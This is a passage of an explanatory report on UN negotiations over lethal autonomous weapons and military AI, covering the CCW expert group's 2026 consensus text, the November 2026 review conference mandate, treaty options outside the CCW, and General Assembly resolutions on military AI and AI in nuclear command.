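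### The expert group reaches a text

In Geneva, the expert group worked from the "rolling text", a draft of elements for an instrument. The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had been revising the draft since 2024. In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to begin them within the CCW. By the end of that year, 46 states had taken this position.

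Another 26 did so in March 2026, when the African parties to the CCW made a joint statement in favour of a binding instrument. Four more followed at the group's last session, from 31 August to early September. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) puts the total at 76. Seventy of those states were parties to the CCW, about 55 per cent of its 128 members.

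Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots, includes in its count states that spoke only through a group. Some of the 76 states have never explicitly supported a binding treaty. The figure is still more informative than the Assembly votes, because these states endorsed a particular draft as a basis for negotiations.

The opponents were also among the most active participants. Russia, the United States and South Korea each spoke ten times or more at the final session. Of the 26 countries that spoke most in March, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. A state that does not want a treaty still has good reason to work on the draft, since the result may one day affect it.

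On 5 September 2026 the group agreed on a text by consensus. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 countries had agreed to it, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That is the number of parties to the CCW, but consensus requires only that none of them object. By the final morning, just 53 states had spoken for themselves in that session's formal meetings. The 76 states had endorsed versions from before the last week of bargaining, so their support does not automatically extend to the final text.

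The group's mandate ended in 2026, and the CCW's review conference had to decide what would follow.

### The review conference of November 2026

Before the conference, seven countries proposed that it start negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. All except Panama were main sponsors of the Assembly's 2025 resolution. Reuters reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. In a video message, Guterres asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

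The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, says that Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak. He says that the parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week. Reuters more cautiously reported that some formal meetings were cancelled. Either way, Russia could hold up the conference without arguing about autonomous weapons.

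Delegates argued over a few words through the last night and, after four in the morning on 21 November, agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Rauf said the parties had avoided the word "negotiate" and had dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

The choice of verb may matter less than the type of document specified. In 2019 the Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a treaty. The CCW's parties have agreed only on "an instrument", so two years of work could end in a political declaration, or in nothing if one party objects.

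The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the agreement a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that it was disappointing but "could have been much worse". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged that it could be viewed positively or negatively, the Associated Press reported. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a legal advocacy group, saw only two more years of delay.

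By any reading, states missed the 2026 deadline that Guterres had set for a treaty, and they had not even agreed to begin negotiations.

### What the resolutions could and could not influence

The resolutions probably helped supporters to organise. Six of the seven governments behind the November proposal had already worked together on the 2025 resolution, and one of the six, Brazil, delivered the joint statements in the expert group. Support for the rolling text also grew after the New York consultations, where officials from many capitals had discussed the subject outside Geneva. The consultations may not have caused that growth, since states had reason to declare their positions anyway as the group's mandate neared its end, and campaigners were lobbying them in both cities.

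The resolutions may also have put pressure on the CCW's parties to make progress, though this is harder to document. Governments that want to keep the subject in the CCW have to show that the CCW can produce something, especially when a large majority in the General Assembly could move the subject elsewhere. The parties agreed on the expert group's mandate in November 2023, about two weeks after the First Committee's first vote. Preparations for that decision were already under way, so the vote was at most one pressure among several.

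The CCW's parties had already given the expert group the task of completing the elements when the Assembly's 2025 resolution called on them to work towards it, so the Assembly does not deserve credit for the consensus text itself.

The resolutions could not remove Russia's ability to object in Geneva, however many states voted for them. In December 2025, 164 states voted for a text that looked ahead to negotiations. Less than a year later, the CCW's parties left the word "negotiations" out of their mandate because they needed the agreement of states that had voted no.

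### A treaty outside the CCW

After the conference, some observers and former military officials said states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW. States have two well-tested ways to set up such a process, and both avoid a veto.

One option is to use the General Assembly, as states did for the nuclear weapons ban. The Arms Trade Treaty is a closer precedent in one respect, because its negotiators first tried to reach consensus. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013, and the Assembly adopted the treaty by majority vote a few days later. By late 2025 the treaty had 117 parties, including China, which joined in 2020, but not the United States or Russia.

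The other is a conference of willing governments, such as the Oslo Process on cluster munitions. States at the CCW's 2006 review conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate about those weapons. Norway then invited interested states to Oslo in February 2007, and they adopted a ban in Dublin fifteen months later. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined the ban.

Whether a treaty is negotiated in the General Assembly or outside the UN would affect which states take part. Pakistan has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013, but it told the First Committee in 2025 that, as a matter of principle, it does not support major arms control treaties concluded outside the UN. Egypt made a similar complaint about the cluster munitions convention. An Assembly process would have a better chance of keeping such states involved.

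Critics object that the main military powers would not join either kind of treaty, so it would mostly bind states that do not build these weapons. Several of the fifteen states that insist on the CCW have advanced arms industries, and they might stay out too.

Supporters can reply that a ban may influence states that never join it. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, although the United States had not joined the treaty banning them. But this influence has limits. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine. Finland gave notice that it would leave the separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines, citing its border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia.

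Stigma may also work less well against autonomous weapons because outsiders would often struggle to prove a violation. Investigators can identify a cluster munition from its remains, but a drone that strikes under a pilot's control one day may select its own target the next, after a software change.

The CCW does less to ensure that major powers join a treaty than its defenders sometimes imply. A protocol binds only the states that formally accept it, so Russia or the United States could let one pass by consensus and then decline to join. The CCW's advantage is that these governments help to write the rules, which makes them more likely to accept the result but also lets them weaken it.

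For now, the new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait. Rauf expects a move to another forum to depend on whether the work of 2027 and 2028 produces meaningful results and, if it doesn't, whether the states that want a treaty are willing to leave. The fifteen states led by the United Kingdom could be decisive, because they argue for staying in the CCW on the grounds that it can deliver an agreement.

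## The separate resolutions on military AI

The First Committee has a second set of resolutions because a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most military uses of AI, as reports from Ukraine and Gaza show.

In October 2023 New Scientist reported that Ukrainian forces had used a small drone, the Saker Scout, to find and attack Russian targets without an operator's approval. Its source was the drone's developer, who said this had happened only on a small scale. A drone used in this way is an autonomous weapon, so the Austrian-led resolutions cover it. Many other Ukrainian drones count as military AI but not as autonomous weapons, because they use AI only to stay on a target the pilot has already chosen, in case jamming cuts the radio link.

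In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 described Lavender, a program that scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined targets independently. In both accounts a person made the decision, so software of this kind is covered by the resolutions on military AI but not by those on autonomous weapons.

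AI that suggests targets differs little from an autonomous weapon in practice. An officer who takes 20 seconds to approve a name suggested by AI may exercise little more judgement than one who launches a drone with a list of target types. The two sets of resolutions also overlap, since an autonomous weapon that uses AI is a form of military AI. In the preamble to its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons (80/57), the UN General Assembly took note of the first military AI resolution and stressed that the two discussions should complement each other.

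Governments have cited these wars in debates at the UN. In September 2025 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, told the Assembly that rules for AI in weapons were as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. That month Pakistan's defence minister told the Security Council that autonomous munitions had been used in its clash with India in May. According to *Tech Won't Save Us*, an editorial for Reaching Critical Will (Acheson, 2025), most states in the First Committee that autumn pleaded for an end to wars fought with existing weapons rather than a search for new weapons.

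### The military gap in the UN's work on AI

The Assembly's general resolutions on AI apply only to the non-military domain. Resolution 78/265 of March 2024, led by the United States, promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and resolution 78/311 of July 2024, led by China, promotes help for developing countries. Another resolution created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel* (2025) records its adoption on 26 August 2025. The Assembly later appointed the panel's 40 members in a recorded vote, which the United States had requested, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

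*Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 report of the High-level Advisory Body, an expert group Guterres had appointed, recommended the panel and the dialogue. The report listed the use of AI in armed conflict among the risks, but none of its seven main recommendations was for an institution to deal with it.

Leaving out military uses makes agreement easier, but civilian AI can still be contentious. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

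The Security Council has no such restriction, and it can bind states, though any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. It held its first debate on AI in July 2023. At a later debate, on 24 September 2025, Guterres said that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm" (quoted in Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). South Korea, which convened that debate, later told the First Committee that around 80 states and observers had taken part and that it wanted to maintain the momentum. The two debates gave the subject high-level publicity, but neither produced a resolution, and the detailed work remained with the Assembly.

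### From The Hague to resolution 79/239

Governments first organised talks on military AI outside the UN. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Around 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action.

At the same summit, the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to review the legality of such systems, test them, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither Russia nor China endorsed it. The first version contained a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but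 the United States removed this commitment when it revised the text that November.

The Blueprint for Action repeated the commitment. At the second REAIM summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed it, but China did not. Two months later the Netherlands and South Korea brought a resolution to a vote in the First Committee. The Dutch government described the resolution as the result of the 2023 call to action, according to Worthy News' *UN Backs Artificial Intelligence For Army* (2024). At the UN every member state could take part, including Russia, which the Netherlands had not invited to the summit in The Hague.

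The Assembly adopted the text as resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024. In its operative paragraphs, the Assembly affirms that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies at every stage of military AI, from development to use. It encourages states to address the opportunities and risks, share good practices and narrow the gap between developed and developing countries. It also asks the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others, report on them and list existing and emerging proposals for rules. The request focuses specifically on areas other than autonomous weapons because the sponsors wanted to keep the new subject out of the expert group's area of work.

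The resulting report, published in June 2025, was the first by a Secretary-General on military AI, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Guterres encouraged states to begin a dedicated and inclusive process on military AI. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous research body in Geneva, supported the discussion with expert meetings and studies, including a policy "road map" published that summer.

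### The 2025 vote

The next resolution, 80/58, provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The table compares the votes on the two military AI resolutions with the vote on a third text, about AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

| Resolution | First Committee (yes–no–abstain) | Plenary (yes–no–abstain) | States voting no in the plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79/239 (2024) | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 | North Korea, Russia |
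| 80/58 (2025) | 166–5–5 | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command (2025) | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

The 2025 committee figures come from Klare, though an automatically generated record by UN Transcripts gives 163 yes votes for resolution 80/58. That year's plenary figures come from the United Nations.

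When the Netherlands introduced the 2025 draft, it called for a "gradual step by step approach" and said that it did not presume a fixed endpoint. The draft had 63 co-sponsors. The UN secretariat put the cost of the exchanges at $77,600, mostly for interpretation and documents.

The United States voted for the 2024 resolution but against the new one a year later, saying it risked starting a path towards a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. That is a strong claim about a three-day discussion with no power to decide anything, but the worry that one step leads to another has some basis. In two years, the autonomous weapons resolutions went from requesting a report to looking ahead to negotiations.

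The United States also rejected any mention of human rights law in connection with military AI, although in the same session it voted for the paragraph affirming that this law applies to autonomous weapons. It said it welcomed discussions outside the UN. Three months later, at the third REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, the United States and China both declined to sign a list of 20 non-binding principles. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that the signatories said governments should assess the risks in more detail and document decisions so that someone remains accountable. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear that rivals will not observe them.

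Russia objected that the idea of "responsible" use was a Western concept unknown to humanitarian law. It said that states could discuss military AI at no extra cost in the UN Disarmament Commission, an existing body open to all members. Belarus wanted to leave the subject to that commission and the CCW's expert group. Iran thought it premature to claim that even humanitarian law fully applies to AI, a position that would leave soldiers with fewer legal limits when they use AI.

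Some of the criticism came from states that voted for the resolution. Mexico complained that the sponsors were deciding in advance what "responsible" meant, that REAIM was a conversation among small groups of like-minded countries, and that there was resistance to a clear reference to human control. Egypt, a member of the core group behind the draft, also wanted stronger language on human control and more attention to risks than to opportunities. India supported the resolution but said it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict.

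China neither opposed resolution 80/58 nor abstained on it in the plenary, unlike on the autonomous weapons text. Resolution 80/58 proposes no limits on any particular weapon, which makes it easier to accept.

### The Geneva exchanges

The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were open to all states, international organisations, civil society, academia and industry, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Small Wars Journal (2026) noted that earlier initiatives on military AI had come from individual states or organisations, whereas the Assembly had mandated these exchanges.

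The United States did not attend the meeting, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026), an account by three participants from human rights organisations, adds that Israel and most of the large technology companies that supply armed forces took no active part. The meeting therefore lacked some of the governments and firms with the most experience of the technology.

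Over thirteen sessions, participants discussed what "AI in the military domain" means, each stage of the technology's life cycle, cyber operations, biological and chemical weapons, nuclear command and the gap between advanced militaries and the rest. One recent example of military AI was the Maven Smart System, which American forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the air strikes of February to April 2026. Many speakers warned that such tools speed up decisions, leaving officers less time to notice an error or prevent an escalation.

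States disagreed over how to respond to military AI, with proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia firmly opposed binding measures. India's ambassador said that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines" and asked for fair access to AI for developing countries, NDTV reported. India's position is compatible with Russia's, since a government can insist on human responsibility without wanting a treaty to enforce it. Participants largely agreed that they should meet again but reached no consensus on other next steps.

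Joris and colleagues criticise the meeting for concentrating on humanitarian law and treating human rights mostly as an ethical matter. Their best example is the data a targeting program may depend on, such as facial images, phone records and movements that a government collected through mass surveillance, often before any fighting began. Privacy law governs that collection whatever one thinks of India's position on human rights in wartime. Their argument is weaker when they present resolution 78/265 as a foundation for military rules, because the Assembly explicitly limited it to non-military AI.

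They also complain that companies received little attention in the official sessions, although many military systems depend on their cloud services, models and maintenance. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR suggested building on the rules that states have developed for AI in general. Some of these, such as the EU's AI Act, place duties directly on firms. But the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so governments would have to extend such duties to those systems.

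### What followed in autumn 2026

UNIDIR took up the role of companies that October. It had set up a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security over the summer, with money from all five major nuclear powers. On 20 October its director, Robin Geiss, announced three further pieces of work, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026):

- a forum on military AI for governments, companies, researchers and civil society, due to open two days later;
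- voluntary guidelines for responsible behaviour by industry;
- an initiative on the misuse of AI by armed groups, which Geiss said were already using it for planning and logistics.

Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. Joint funding by the United States, Russia and China is unusual, but it commits none of them to any rule. Two of the three had voted against the Assembly's own exchanges.

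The First Committee adopted a third resolution on military AI that autumn. The announcement on South Korea's official website, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), listed "structured dialogue" among the topics, which suggests a more organised continuation of the June exchanges. After those exchanges, Vestner and Cleobury wrote in *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) that there was a chance to bring the scattered discussions into one permanent forum. They expected this to be difficult because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to develop norms together.

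### AI and the command of nuclear weapons

The same South Korean announcement overlooks a text from the previous year when it calls the resolution the UN's only one on military AI. In 2025 Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico led a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, according to fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN's Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025). These systems detect an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that the sponsors feared a technical fault in AI could lead to accidental use of nuclear weapons. For instance, false or corrupted data could make leaders believe that missiles were on their way.

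In the first operative paragraph, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Assembly "demands" that human control and oversight of these systems be maintained until nuclear weapons are eliminated. In the second, it urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines confirming that AI will not autonomously initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons. The military AI resolutions contain no such demand.

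Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the text in the plenary; China, India and Pakistan did not. Yet the United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. The dispute is therefore unlikely to be about whether a machine should order a launch. A nuclear-armed state could accept that principle and still object to the resolution's coverage of the whole command system, including sensors and communications, and to its request that governments explain in public how they control that system.

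Disarmament politics probably explain most of the abstentions. All six lead sponsors belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In the plenary, the nuclear command text received 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The annual resolution supporting the treaty received 119 votes in favour, 45 against and 12 abstentions on the same day. This suggests that many allies of nuclear-armed states did not want to vote against human control but would not support a text from the treaty's advocates.

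### Does the broader discussion compete with a treaty?

Some supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons worry that the broader discussion draws time and attention away from it. Governments can show concern about military AI by endorsing principles of "responsible" use, which require little of them. The 2025 session offers some support for this worry. The Assembly arranged a new meeting on military AI but did not renew the New York consultations on autonomous weapons. South Korea, one of the two lead sponsors, also abstained in committee on the paragraph that looked ahead to negotiations on autonomous weapons.

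The sponsors reply that the two efforts complement each other, and they wrote the division of labour into resolution 79/239. Separate tracks also have a practical advantage. If states sent decision-support software to the expert group, as Belarus would prefer, the group would have to reach consensus on a far larger subject. The Netherlands has worked on both tracks, and its ambassador chaired the expert group when it agreed on a text less than three months after the June exchanges. Campaigners can also pursue both. At the broader meeting, Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

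The exchanges have taken up three days so far, too little time to explain the slow progress towards a treaty. Competition for diplomats' time could become more serious in 2027 and 2028, when the CCW's parties are due to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. A small delegation may have only one diplomat to follow those talks, the Assembly's discussions of military AI, UNIDIR's forum and any further REAIM summit.
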